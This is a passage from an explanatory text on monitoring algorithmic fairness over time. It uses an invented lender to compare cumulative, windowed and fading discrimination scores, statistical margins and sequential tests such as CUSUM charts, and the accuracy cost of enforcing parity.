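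The constant l prevents division by zero before both groups have had an applicant. It also lowers both rates, proportionally more for the group with fewer applicants. Suppose l = 1 and the lender has accepted 3 of 6 people from group A and 2 of 4 from group B. Both groups have an acceptance rate of 1/2, but the formula gives 3/7 − 2/5, or about 0.03. The distortion soon becomes negligible. After a full month, the score is 0.1999 instead of 0.20.

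*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026), a tool for monitoring fairness while a system runs, lets the operator smooth each rate towards a chosen prior value p with weight k. The usual formula is (a + kp)/(n + k), and adding l to the denominator is the same as choosing a prior of 0. With p = 0.5 and k = 1, the two rates in the small example become 3.5/7 and 2.5/5, and the false gap disappears. Prati and de Faria prefer to report no value when a denominator is zero, because filling in 0 or 1, as is common, creates artificial steps in a monitoring chart.

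### Chunks, windows and fading weights

A score per chunk uses the same counters, reset to zero at the start of each chunk. It is easy to explain, but it understates a change in the middle of a chunk because it averages the decisions before and after the change. If the lender's parity gap rose from 0 to 0.20 halfway through a month, that month's score would be about 0.10.

A sliding window covers the last W cases and moves forward with each new one. The lender adds the newest case to the counters and subtracts the case that has just become too old:

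n_B ← n_B + (1 if the new case is from B) − (1 if the departing case is from B)

The other three counters work the same way. The lender has to store the group and decision of each of the last W applicants to subtract them later. Prati and de Faria point out that a windowed score can shift abruptly when an old burst of cases leaves the window. If the lender refused 40 people from group B in one afternoon, the score would rise that day and drop again W cases later, even if nothing unusual happened then.

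The window can also have a fixed duration, as in *FairMon*, where an example specification covers the last 60 seconds and produces a new value every 10 seconds. In quiet periods, a window of fixed duration holds few cases, while one with a fixed number of cases reaches further back in time.

Fading weights avoid both the boundary and the storage. Before adding each new case, the lender multiplies every counter by a factor α slightly below 1:

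n_B ← α × n_B + (1 if the new case is from B)

a_B ← α × a_B + (1 if the new case is from B and accepted)

The ratio a_B/n_B is then a weighted average in which a case that arrived k cases ago has weight α^k. Setting α = 1 gives the cumulative score. *Dynamic Ensemble Size Adjustment for Memory Constrained Mondrian Forest* (2022) uses the same ratio to track a classifier's accuracy, with α = 0.995.

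Prati and de Faria call 1/(1 − α) the memory horizon. It is 200 cases for α = 0.995 and 1,000 for α = 0.999. Cases older than the horizon still affect the score, and with α = 0.999 they carry about 37% of the weight in a long stream. In experiments by Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues, a standard change detector detected changes quickly only when it used a window or fading weights, and fading weights were faster to compute.

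Any score based mainly on recent cases is less reliable for small groups. If group B made up 2% of applicants instead of 40%, the last 1,000 cases would include only about 20 of its members. The lender could fade each group's counters only when a member of that group applies, but a horizon of 1,000 members of group B would then cover 50,000 applications, or more than four years. The equal-opportunity gap has even fewer cases to draw on because it counts only applicants who would repay. At the same 2% share and a base rate of 40%, about 45% of 100-case windows would include no such applicants from group B, leaving the score undefined.

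When labels arrive late, the evaluator must also choose whether the window for this score covers the latest decisions whose labels are known or the latest labels to arrive. If repayment takes a year to establish, both windows cover decisions made by last year's model.

### Three bad months and two generous ones

Suppose the lender accepts 50% of group A every month. It accepts 30% of group B for three months and then decides to bring the cumulative parity gap to 0 by the end of month five. By then 2,000 people from group B will have applied, so 1,000 of them must have loans. The lender has already made 360 of these loans, so it must accept 640 of the 800 applicants in months four and five, or 80%. Its current parity gap in those months is therefore 0.50 − 0.80 = −0.30.

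Iosifidis and colleagues calculate the shortfall at any moment as

n_B × (a_A/n_A) − a_B

At the end of month three, this is 1,200 × 0.5 − 360 = 240. These 240 loans are in addition to the 400 that group B would receive in the next two months at group A's rate.

The four ways of scoring give the following parity gaps, if applicants from both groups arrive evenly through each month:

| End of month | Group B accepted | That month alone | Last 3,000 cases | Fading, α = 0.999 | Cumulative |
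|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 30% | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 80% | −0.300 | 0.033 | −0.122 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 80% | −0.300 | −0.133 | −0.235 | 0.000 |

After month four, the scores differ on which group is worse off. An auditor who tolerates a gap of up to 0.10 in either direction would pass the lender on the windowed and cumulative scores and fail it on the other two. After month five, the cumulative score shows no gap, but the same auditor would fail the lender on the other three scores for discriminating against group A.

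If the lender had accepted 50% of group B from month four onwards, its monthly gap would have fallen to 0 immediately. The cumulative gap would still have been 0.12 after month five and would not have reached 0.05 until month twelve.

Catching up is also expensive. Only 160 of the 400 group B applicants each month would repay, so at least half of the 320 monthly loans would go bad. Each additional month at 30% adds 10 percentage points to the acceptance rate needed for a two-month recovery. After five bad months the lender would have to accept every group B applicant, and after six it could not recover in two months.

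### Whether to make past gaps good

Iosifidis and colleagues favour cumulative scores because gaps that seem negligible one at a time can add up to significant discrimination. They cite *Measuring Racial Discrimination*, a 2004 report by the US National Research Council, for evidence that small pay gaps at hiring between black and white college graduates grew over the years. They also argue that a classifier tends to amplify the biases in its data and reinforce its own errors. A lender with a steady parity gap of 0.04 might never exceed its monthly tolerance, yet it would make 192 fewer loans a year to group B than parity requires.

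The pay gaps provide less support than they seem to, because they concern the same people throughout their careers, and someone who starts on a lower salary may carry the difference into every later rise. Most people who apply for a loan in April are not the ones the lender refused in January, so their disadvantages do not compound in the same way unless the earlier refusals also affect them, for instance through the model's training data.

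The main objection to compensation is that it benefits different people from those who were refused. The lender refused 840 people from group B in the first three months, and 240 of them would have received loans at group A's rate. The 240 extra loans in months four and five go to later applicants from the same group. The lender may also refuse somebody from group A whose record is as good as that of an accepted applicant from group B. Iosifidis and colleagues themselves call a negative parity gap reverse discrimination, but the cumulative score is still positive at the end of month four, when the monthly gap is −0.30.

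A defender of compensation can answer that some of the harm falls on the group as a whole. If most of group B lives in one district, three months of refusals may mean fewer shops and repairs there, and later loans to other residents can undo part of that harm. This answer is more persuasive for some kinds of decision, such as business loans, than for others, such as bail.

The lender could instead reconsider its old refusals. Approving 240 of the 840 would bring the corrected cumulative gap to 0 without favouring group B in any month, and the loans would go to people the lender had turned away. Some of them would no longer want the money, and the lender would still have to decide which 240 to approve.

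The objection is a good reason not to use the cumulative score as a target for new decisions, but the score is still worth computing, because without the cumulative counters nobody would know about the 240 missing loans. Even FABBOO, the algorithm that Iosifidis and colleagues built to reduce cumulative gaps, chooses its threshold from a window of recent cases, because using the whole history would make it slow to adapt.

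A compromise is to require parity over each fixed period. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) developed "fairness shields", which override some of a classifier's decisions to enforce group fairness over a finite horizon or a series of periods, while interfering as little as possible. Under a quarterly rule, the lender would have had to correct the disparity by the end of month three, and any that remained would not have carried over into month four.

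### What long averages hide and short windows miss

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) prove in *Algorithmic Fairness* that each new case can change an average over t cases by at most 1/t, so a cumulative score becomes steadily less sensitive to new cases. Suppose the lender has accepted 50% of group A and 30% of group B for two years, and in month 25 a faulty update makes it refuse everyone in group B. The monthly parity gap jumps from 0.20 to 0.50, but the cumulative gap rises only from 0.20 to 0.212.

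A cumulative score is also slow to reflect improvement in a classifier. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2022) notes that test-then-train evaluation includes all the early results, which are often poor because the model has had little training, and recommends windows or fading weights as a remedy. A lender whose first model was badly biased would still have a poor cumulative score long after replacing the model.

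Baumeister and colleagues used *FairMon* to compare how often the Google Play Store moderated content automatically in different languages during December 2025. The daily share of automated moderation was consistently above 90% for Italian and English. For German it often fell below 80% but came close to 100% at weekends. A monthly average would have shown the gap between German and the other two languages, but not that it nearly closed every weekend. They suggest that a shortage of moderators fluent in some languages may contribute to such differences.

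Cumulative scores can also show a gap that did not exist in any month. Suppose a lender accepts 60% of both groups in a month when 600 people from group A and 200 from group B apply. The next month the lender has less money to lend and accepts 20% of both groups, with 200 applicants from A and 600 from B. The parity gap is 0 in each month, but over both months the lender has accepted 400 of 800 people from group A and 240 of 800 from group B, a cumulative gap of 0.20. The months play the same role as the university departments in the example of conditional parity. Windows and fading weights also have this problem whenever they span a change in both the acceptance rate and the mix of applicants.

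Short windows have the opposite weakness. In a month with 400 applicants from group B, a persistent parity gap of 0.04 is hard to distinguish from chance, and a fixed monthly limit of 0.10 would rarely catch it. Amazon SageMaker Clarify, a commercial monitoring service, checks each scheduled window separately, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*. That study tests an alternative called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which adds up excesses from one window to the next. In its usual form, and with the study's settings, the monitor keeps a sum S that starts at 0:

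S ← max(0, S + gap − 0.11)

The 0.11 is the sum of a tolerated gap of 0.10 and a slack of 0.01. The monitor raises an alert once S exceeds 0.10. A gap of 0.15 adds 0.04 to S each month and triggers an alert in the third month. A steady gap of 0.04 never triggers one, so the operator would have to lower the tolerance to catch it, which would also cause more false alarms.

The study ran this monitor on 21 combinations of model and data set. It first adjusted each model's decision thresholds to reduce the parity gap, then simulated a shift after deployment that moved the gap 60% of the way back to its original value. The shift raised the gap in most combinations but lowered it where the adjustment had made it worse. Nine of the 21 triggered an alert within two steps of deployment because their gaps were too large from the start. Another five triggered one seven or eight steps into the simulated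 shift, and the other seven never did. One of those seven reached a gap of about 0.13 but did not stay there long enough to trigger an alert. The study observed no real drift. *KAISEN* (2026) applies CUSUM to gaps between patient subgroups in clinical risk models and describes itself as an initial probe.

### Outcomes and probabilities

All these scores count decisions that the lender actually made. A different question is what chance applicants had of being accepted. Cano and colleagues separate the two with a sequence of coin tosses, in which p_i is the probability of heads on toss i and x_i is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. After t tosses they define three quantities:

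- outcome fairness: (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_t)/t
- bias fairness: (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_t)/t
- current fairness: p_t

"Bias" here means only the coin's probability of heads. To compare two groups, we give each its own coin, where heads means acceptance, and subtract one probability from the other. The probability for group B is the share of its potential applicants whom the current model would accept. The classifier need not be random, because chance enters through who happens to apply.

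Suppose that in one month both groups had a 42% chance of acceptance, and the lender accepted 258 of 600 people from group A and 160 of 400 from group B. The outcome gap is 0.03 and the probability gap is 0. The outcome gap measures how the lender treated the people who applied. An auditor checking whether the lender's process was even-handed, allowing for luck in who applied, needs the average probabilities. Someone deciding whether to keep the present model needs the current probabilities. At the end of month five in the compensation example, the cumulative outcome gap of 0 and the current gap of −0.30 are both correct.

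Outcomes are also much easier to measure. Cano and colleagues track them exactly with a single stored number R, updated after each toss by

R ← (x_t + (t − 1) × R)/t

This works no matter how the probabilities change. A monitor can't observe the probabilities directly, so it has to estimate them, with a margin of error, using assumptions about how they change. If they stay fixed, R is a reasonable estimate. If each acceptance or refusal shifts the next probability by a known amount, the monitor can subtract the accumulated shift from each outcome, average the results to estimate the starting probability, and then add the shift back.

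An observer who makes a wrong assumption about how decisions are generated can be confident in a false conclusion. Cano and colleagues describe a process that switches, very rarely, between a coin with a 90% chance of heads and one with a 10% chance. In the long run, half the tosses are heads. But an observer who assumes a single fixed coin could watch one long run of mostly heads and conclude that the process is permanently biased. Without any assumptions, nobody can predict the long-run average, because a lender that has refused everyone so far might accept everyone from tomorrow.

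Equal outcomes are also easy to produce artificially. Cano and colleagues give a rule that accepts the next person if the acceptance rate so far is at or below a target and refuses them otherwise. After t decisions, the rate is within 1/t of the target. A lender that applied this rule separately to each group, with a 50% target, would soon have an outcome gap close to 0, even though it ignored everything about its applicants except their group.

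Cano and colleagues treat current and average probability as two ends of a spectrum, and leave the discounted averages that lie between them for future work. The fading counters already give a rough estimate of such an average, with a lag that depends on α. In the compensation example, group B's chance of a loan rises from 30% to 80% at the start of month four, but by the end of that month the fading estimate with α = 0.999 has reached only 62%.

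## Telling a real gap from sampling noise

In its first month, the invented lender accepted 50% of applicants from group A and 30% from group B, but these rates only estimate each group's chance of getting a loan. The lender needs a margin of error to judge whether a gap comes from the classifier or from luck. Continual monitoring makes this harder because anyone who checks often enough will eventually see a large gap by chance.

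### The margin on one month's gap

Count each acceptance as 1 and each refusal as 0. If a group's chance of acceptance is p, one decision has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent decisions has variance p(1 − p)/n. The two groups consist of different people, so the variances of their rates add up. The standard error of the difference is therefore

SE = √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B )

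For the parity gap this is √(0.25/600 + 0.21/400), or about 0.031. In large samples, about 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, which gives a margin of 0.06. The other scores use the same formula but count fewer people:

| Score | People counted in A and B | Gap | Margin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity gap | 600 and 400 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.14 to 0.26 |
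| Equal-opportunity gap | 360 and 160 | 0.075 | 0.085 | −0.01 to 0.16 |
| False-positive gap | 240 and 240 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.025 to 0.125 |
| Precision gap | 300 and 120 | 0 | 0.064 | −0.064 to 0.064 |

The equal-opportunity and false-positive gaps are the same size, but only the false-positive gap can be distinguished from 0 with one month of data. The measured precision gap is 0, but the true gap could be six points in either direction.

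The smaller group determines most of the margin. If 950 of the 1,000 applicants came from group A and 50 from group B, the margin on the parity gap would be 0.13. The margin on the equal-opportunity gap would be about 0.21, because only 20 of those 50 would repay.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as much data. Pooling two months like the first would give an equal-opportunity gap of 0.075 ± 0.060, enough to rule out 0. But if the lender updates its model between the months, the pooled figure describes a mixture of two models.

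*KAISEN*, which audits simulated clinical risk models, reports a minimum detectable effect next to each gap, which is the smallest true gap that a test has an 80% chance of detecting. It equals about 2.8 standard errors. For the lender, it is about 0.09 for parity and 0.12 for equal opportunity. The test would miss a true equal-opportunity gap of 0.075 in about six months out of ten.

In *KAISEN*, the gap between age groups averaged 0.113 and was not statistically significant for any of 16 simulated diseases. The minimum detectable effect was 0.33, so the test was unlikely to detect a gap that small. The gap between racial groups averaged 0.274 and was significant for 11 diseases, while the gap by food security was smaller, at 0.185, but significant for all 16. The smallest racial group had about nine patients with the disease, compared with 123 in the smaller food-security group.

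The change in a parity gap between two separate months has twice the variance of a single month's gap. For the lender, the margin of error on that change is about 0.085, so a rise from 0.20 to 0.28 could be chance. Running the updated and original models on the same cases gives a better comparison, because much of the random variation in who applied cancels out. Ceross and Zhu (2026) study this comparison in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*.

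The intervals can still be too narrow. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits of the true-positive rate with 1,250 cases per reporting period. The 95% intervals built from resampled data contained the true change 92.20% of the time with one standard method and only 84.55% with another. An auditor using the second method would miss the true change about three times as often as intended.

### What repeated checking does

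Suppose the lender treats both groups alike and tests for a gap every month at the 95% level. The chance of at least one false alarm is 46% in a year (1 − 0.95¹²) and 84% in three years. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) points out that ordinary tests assume a sample size fixed in advance, so they are not valid if an auditor stops as soon as a result looks significant.

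A fixed tolerance does not reliably separate a real gap from sampling noise. If both groups have a true acceptance rate of 42%, chance alone pushes the monthly gap past 0.10 about once in 600 months when group B has 400 applicants, and about once in 6 months when it has 50.

Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, distinguish two guarantees. A pointwise bound is correct at any one chosen time with probability at least 1 − δ. A uniform bound has the same probability of being correct at all times together. They show the difference with a fair coin that scores 1 for heads and −1 for tails. After t tosses, the interval

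average ± √( (2/t) × ln(2/δ) )

contains the true mean of 0 with probability at least 1 − δ. Yet someone who watches forever is certain to see it fail at some point, because the average keeps making excursions that shrink slightly more slowly than 1/√t. The proof relies on extremely long sequences, more than 10¹⁷ tosses for δ = 0.05. It therefore says little about how many false alarms a lender would get in its first few years.

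A simple way to get a uniform bound is to divide the permitted error probability δ among the checks. If check t gets 6δ/(π²t²), the shares add up to δ even if the checks continue forever. With δ = 0.05, the first month gets about 0.03 and the twelfth about 0.0002. The margin on the lender's parity gap in month twelve would be about 0.11 instead of 0.06.

Henzinger and colleagues also use a tighter bound, which groups the checks into stretches of increasing length. To apply it to a parity gap, match each applicant from group A with one from group B and let t be the number of pairs. The margin is then

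√( 4.256 × (2 ln(1.283 × ln 4t) + ln(2/δ)) / t )

After one month the lender has 400 pairs, so the uniform bound gives a margin of 0.295 and the pointwise formula above gives 0.136. Both exceed 0.06 because they allow for the worst case at any sample size. With the uniform bound, the lender could not distinguish its gap of 0.20 from 0 until the third month.

As the word "static" in the title indicates, these bounds assume that the probabilities behind the decisions stay fixed. If the lender retrains its model every month, the interval narrows around an average across the models that may not describe any of them.

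The method also becomes much weaker when the monitor cannot observe everything that affects the decisions. The monitor then needs an estimate of how quickly the effect of the process's starting point fades. In one simulated lending example, with a cautious estimate, the monitor would need about 10¹² observations to reduce its margin of error on the parity gap to 0.1.

In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) consider an owner who may keep changing the model while the audited property stays the same. For parity, the number of labelled cases an auditor needs depends on how varied the permitted updates are.

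### Tests that allow continuous checking

Chugg and colleagues turn the audit into a betting game. A sceptic starts with 1 unit of money. Before each round she chooses a stake λ, and then sees one decision from each group. If a and b are 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a refusal, the round multiplies her money by

1 + λ(a − b)

With λ = 0.4, the bettor's money is multiplied by 1.4 if the lender accepts the applicant from group A and refuses the one from group B. It is multiplied by 0.6 in the reverse case and stays the same if both get the same decision. If both groups have the same chance of a loan, the expected multiplier is 1 whatever she stakes. By Ville's inequality, the chance of her money ever reaching 1/α units is then at most α. She can therefore declare the lender unfair once she has 20 units, with at most a 5% risk of a false verdict, no matter how often she checks.

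For the invented lender, 35% of pairs favour group A and 15% favour group B, so the best stake is 0.4. At the resulting growth rate, the sceptic would reach 20 units after about 73 pairs, less than a week of applications. If the acceptance rates were 50% and 46%, she would need about 1,870 pairs, or nearly five months. A real auditor would take longer, because the procedure starts with a stake of 0 and has to estimate a good one from the results.

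The basic test checks whether the rates are exactly equal, so with enough data it would flag a lender for a trivial gap. Chugg and colleagues extend it to allow some difference between the rates, and to handle models and populations that change.

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) sets a tolerance for the gap. After each case, the auditor compares how well the data fit the best explanation with a gap above the tolerance and the best one with a gap within it. The audit stops when one fits much better than the other, or when the auditor runs out of cases. With a tolerance of 0.10, the lender's first-month data fit a gap above the tolerance about 170 times better than a gap within it. If group B's acceptance rate had been 38% instead of 30%, that ratio would have been only about 1.2.

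Many audits ended without a verdict when the model's gap was close to the tolerance. Equal-opportunity audits needed more cases than parity audits because they could use only people with positive labels. Pitsiorlas and colleagues treat their stopping limits as practical settings and do not claim an exact error rate for them.

### How a CUSUM chart works

A CUSUM chart, as described earlier, adds up excesses from one check to the next. *KAISEN* measures them from a baseline instead of a fixed tolerance:

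C ← max(0, C + (gap − μ₀) − κ)

where μ₀ is the average gap in a baseline period and κ is a small allowance. The chart raises an alarm when C reaches a threshold h. Suppose the lender's baseline is 0.20 and κ is 0.005. *KAISEN*'s middle setting puts h at six standard deviations of the baseline gap, which is about 0.184 for the lender.

| Month | Parity gap | Gap minus 0.205 | C |
|---|---|---|---|
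| 1 | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.17 | −0.035 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.055 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.045 | 0.135 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 0.055 | 0.190 |

No month is more than 0.06 from the baseline, so checking each month separately would have found nothing unusual. The chart raises an alarm in month six because the last four gaps were all high. The rule max(0, …) keeps the running total from going negative in good months, because a negative total would hide a later rise.

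This version detects only increases in the gap, so a lender with a steady gap of 0.20 would be unlikely to trigger it. The same lender would trigger an alert in the second month under the fixed limit of 0.11 in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*.

The average run length of a CUSUM chart is the expected number of checks before a false alarm, and its detection delay is the number of checks between a real change and the alarm. Raising the alarm threshold h increases both.

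### Results with simulated shifts

*KAISEN* tested its chart on 16 simulated diseases, each in three simulated cohorts, for a total of 48 runs. For each window of 1,200 patients, the chart tracked the larger of two gaps between two insurance groups: the gap in true-positive rates and the gap in false-positive rates. From window 20 on, the researchers lowered the model's scores for patients in the disadvantaged group who had the disease.

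| Threshold, in standard deviations | Shifts detected | Mean delay, in windows | False alarms | Average run length, in windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 1.46 | 59 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 2.50 | 27 | 21 |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2.87 | 11 | 52 |

The delays exclude shifts that the chart missed, which makes the strict threshold look better than it is. Each run had only 12 monitored windows before the shift, so the average run length of 52 comes from adding up short runs.

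At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three cohorts, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. A threshold that works well in one population may therefore work badly in another. The baseline may be part of the problem, because *KAISEN* estimates it from only eight windows. With a standard deviation of about 0.05 per window, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.018, more than three times the allowance κ. If the estimate is one standard error too low, C rises by an average of 0.013 per window even though nothing has changed.

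The study of post-processing constraints simulated a shift that undid part of each model's adjustment. Of its 21 pairs of model and data set, nine triggered an alert almost immediately because their gaps were still above 0.10, five triggered one during the shift, and seven never did.

The seven pairs that produced no alerts provide little evidence of robustness. In six of them, the gap was below 0.10 both before and after the adjustment, so a shift between those two values could not have triggered an alert. The five alerts during the shift all came from the same law-school records, which the study used twice.

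Two of the nine early alerts came from random forests trained on student records and on a health survey. The study chose their thresholds on the training records, which random forests fit almost perfectly. Thresholds chosen on separate records would have given gaps of 0.007 and 0.037, so these alerts correctly identified a faulty adjustment.

Six other early alerts came from the COMPAS data and a US census survey, where very small groups distorted the gaps. The COMPAS test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and the study measured the gap between the highest and lowest groups. With groups of fewer than 30 records excluded, the adjustment reduced the gap for all six models. Four of them would still have triggered an alert within two steps. The other two, with gaps of 0.114 and 0.078, would not have triggered one until the simulated shift.

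In both studies, the researchers chose the size and timing of the shift. The results therefore show how a monitor responds to a known change, but not how often gaps widen in practice. Estimating that requires observed cases of fairness drift.

### Monitors that run alongside the classifier

A runtime monitor updates its estimate as each event arrives, which takes little computation. Henzinger and colleagues' monitors took 13 to 54 microseconds per step on an ordinary laptop when the whole process was observable.

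Baumeister and colleagues write their monitors in RTLola, a language for computing statistics from streams of time-stamped events. The monitor first has to assemble separate cases from the stream. For COMPAS, it links each defendant's risk score to any new offence within 730 days, adds the result to the group's counters, and discards the individual record.

The monitor mixes each group's rate with a prior value, using the smoothing formula above, to prevent early false alarms. In a simulated hiring process, both groups started from a prior of 0.5 with a weight of 24 cases, and the tolerance was 0.10. The monitor gave constant alerts from about the 85th time point when men had a 50% chance of being hired and women had a 20% chance, and gave no alerts when both had a 50% chance.

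The prior does not guarantee any particular rate of false alarms. In another simulation, 2,000 groups of 100 students applied for seminar places under a rule designed to equalise acceptance rates between men and women. With a prior weight of 54 and a tolerance of 0.085, the monitor still gave 1,031 alerts. Baumeister and colleagues suggest choosing both settings by simulation, but this requires a reasonable estimate of how many people will apply.

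Baumeister and colleagues also replayed the COMPAS records from 2013 and 2014 in order. The monitor could not confirm any false positive for two years, the time needed to establish whether a defendant reoffended. It then detected unfairness in less than a month. They consider the wait minor for a system in long use. It is more serious for a classifier that the operator retrains every month, since the operator would have retrained it 24 times before the monitor could confirm a false positive from the first version.

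### When the group is missing or guessed

All these margins depend on the lender knowing who belongs to which group. Suppose it guesses from names and addresses, and wrongly assigns 20% of each group to the other. The guessed group A then has 560 people, of whom 264 got loans, and the guessed group B has 440, of whom 156 did. The measured parity gap is 0.117 ± 0.061, an interval that excludes the true value of 0.20. More data would narrow the interval but would not correct the error caused by the wrong guesses.

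The lender can correct the estimate if it knows how common the errors are and they are unrelated to the decisions. Here, true members of group A make up 85.7% of guessed group A and 27.3% of guessed group B, a difference of 0.584. Dividing the gap and its margin by 0.584 gives 0.20 ± 0.10.

Errors that are correlated with the decisions can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose the guess is right only for the 200 members of group B who live in one poor district, and the other 200 are counted in group A. If the lender accepts 20% of the first 200 and 40% of the other 200, the measured gap is 0.275.

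Missing answers have similar effects. If 100 people from group B didn't state their group and the lender accepted 60 of them, the remaining 300 have an acceptance rate of 20%, so the gap appears to be 0.30. *KAISEN* notes that protected attributes in real health records are often missing or badly coded, a problem that its simulated data does not have.

### Several small groups at once

Combining attributes quickly produces tiny groups. Two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, each with 25 people if the lender's 1,000 applicants were spread evenly. Even if everyone had the same 42% chance of a loan, the difference between the highest and lowest acceptance rates would average about 0.43. Testing each combination separately at the 5% level would give about two false findings a month.

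The formula for the standard error is also unreliable in very small groups. If the lender refuses all eight applicants from some combination, the estimated variance is 0, as if the group's chance of a loan were known to be 0. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) therefore uses a test based on the standard error for large groups and a Bayesian one for small groups. The Bayesian test starts with a range of possible acceptance rates and updates it with the data. If every rate is equally plausible beforehand, eight refusals give a 95% interval from 0.3% to 34%, which includes group B's overall rate of 30%.

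*KAISEN* found its largest gaps where it had the least data. The gap across combinations of race and insurance averaged 0.703, but the smallest combination had only about three patients with the disease. Across combinations of income and race, the calculated minimum detectable effect was 2.98, even though no gap can exceed 1. *KAISEN* therefore reports these gaps but does not claim them as findings.

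*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) uses the term "no-power zone" for gaps too small to detect at a given group size. A rule that ignores groups of fewer than 30 people removes many false alarms, but the monitor would then never report discrimination against such a group. An operator could combine a small group's cases over several months, although a model that changes every month may no longer treat the group as it did when the first cases came in.

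## What a lower discrimination score costs in accuracy

The invented lender could close its parity gap next month by making fewer loans to group A and more to group B. The number of extra mistakes this would cause depends on who is close to the threshold, whether the repayment records are right, and how the lender counts mistakes. Some researchers have proved that fairness must reduce accuracy, and others have measured a reduction close to zero. These findings are compatible because they rest on different assumptions and measures.

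### Why there is a cost in the ideal case

If the lender allows only decision rules with a parity gap of 0, it chooses from a smaller set of rules, and the best rule in that set cannot be more accurate than the best rule in the full set. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, write F(τ) for the performance lost when fairness must be at least τ. As τ rises, F either stays the same or rises.

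The argument assumes that the labels are correct and that future applicants resemble past ones. It also concerns the best possible rule, which training on limited data may not find. In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan endorse an earlier remark that a constraint can simplify a model and so make it more accurate on new cases.

The lender must also be maximising accuracy to begin with. If an applicant has a chance q of repaying, accepting is right with probability q and refusing with probability 1 − q. Accepting therefore adds 2q − 1 to the expected number of correct decisions, which is a gain when q exceeds 0.5. A lender with a threshold of 0.7 is maximising profit instead, because a bad loan loses it 7/3 of what a good loan earns. If it accepted 48 more people from group B, each with a 60% chance of repaying, its parity gap would fall to 0.08 and it would make about 10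 more correct decisions, but it would lose money on those loans.

### The cheapest way to reach parity

Suppose the lender cares only about accuracy and its monthly figures came from a threshold of 0.5. To reach parity, it must accept the same share r of each group. For any r, it does best by accepting the applicants in each group who are most likely to repay, until it reaches that share. This means using one threshold, t_A, for group A and another, t_B, for group B.

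*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) proves that group-specific thresholds are optimal under parity. They are also optimal when false-positive rates must be equal, though the threshold values differ. The proof for equal false-positive rates considers any rule that accepts some weak applicants while refusing stronger ones in the same group. Accepting the stronger applicants instead makes room for additional strong applicants at the same false-positive rate, so the original rule was not optimal.

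The lender still has to choose r. Raising it slightly lets in people from group A whose chance of repaying is t_A and people from group B whose chance is t_B. At the best r, the gain from one group cancels the loss from the other:

0.6 × (2t_A − 1) + 0.4 × (2t_B − 1) = 0, or 0.6t_A + 0.4t_B = 0.5

The thresholds move apart, but their average, weighted by group size, stays at 0.5. Menon and Williamson give the general solution. If c is the threshold without a constraint, a is the favoured group's share of applicants and λ is the strength of the constraint, then for the parity gap

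t_A = c + λ(1 − a) and t_B = c − λa

They also solve the case where the classifier cannot use group membership. The threshold for someone with features x is c + λ(P(A | x) − a), where P(A | x) is the probability that a person with those features is in group A. With λ = 0.2, an applicant who looks 90% likely to be from group A faces a threshold of 0.56, and one who looks 30% likely faces 0.44. A member of group B whose record resembles those of group A would therefore face the higher threshold. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends these individual corrections to several protected attributes at once.

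Now suppose the lender keeps its total at 420 loans. Parity means accepting 42% of each group, which is 252 people from A and 168 from B, so the lender must accept 48 fewer people from A and 48 more from B. Suppose the 48 people it now refuses in A have chances of repaying spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.6, averaging 0.55, and the 48 it now accepts in B have chances spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.5, averaging 0.45. The average probability that each of these 96 decisions is correct falls from 0.55 to 0.45, so the lender makes 9.6 fewer correct decisions a month on average.

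| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate, A and B | 50% and 30% | 42% and 42% |
| Overall accuracy | 81.60% | 80.64% |
| Accuracy, A and B | 80.0% and 84.0% | 79.2% and 82.8% |
| Loans that go bad | 42 | 46.8 |
| Precision, A and B | 90% and 90% | 96.7% and 77.1% |
| Equal-opportunity gap | 0.075 | −0.133 |

The new thresholds, 0.6 and 0.4, have a weighted average of 0.52, so they lose slightly more accuracy than parity requires. If the lender could make about 18 more loans, it would accept 43.8% of each group and its accuracy would be 80.68%.

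Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, but the last two rows of the table changed much more. The lender now accepts 81% of the people in group B who would repay and only 68% of those in group A. It also refuses an applicant from group A with a 55% chance of repaying while accepting one from group B with a 45% chance. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) raises this objection to group-specific thresholds and adds that, with calibrated scores, they lower accuracy for at least one group, though in this example they lower it for both.

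Corbett-Davies and Goel also conclude that requiring parity can hurt both majority and minority groups. About 26 of the 48 new borrowers in group B default, and whether the other 22 loans make up for those defaults depends on how much harm a default does. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) likewise identifies cases where constraints meant to increase fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

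### What makes the cost larger or smaller

The loss in accuracy depends mostly on the number of borderline applicants. If the lender had few of them, it would have to go further from the threshold to find 48 people in each group. If their average chances were 0.7 in A and 0.3 in B, the same move would lose 38.4 correct decisions instead of 9.6, and accuracy would fall to 77.8%.

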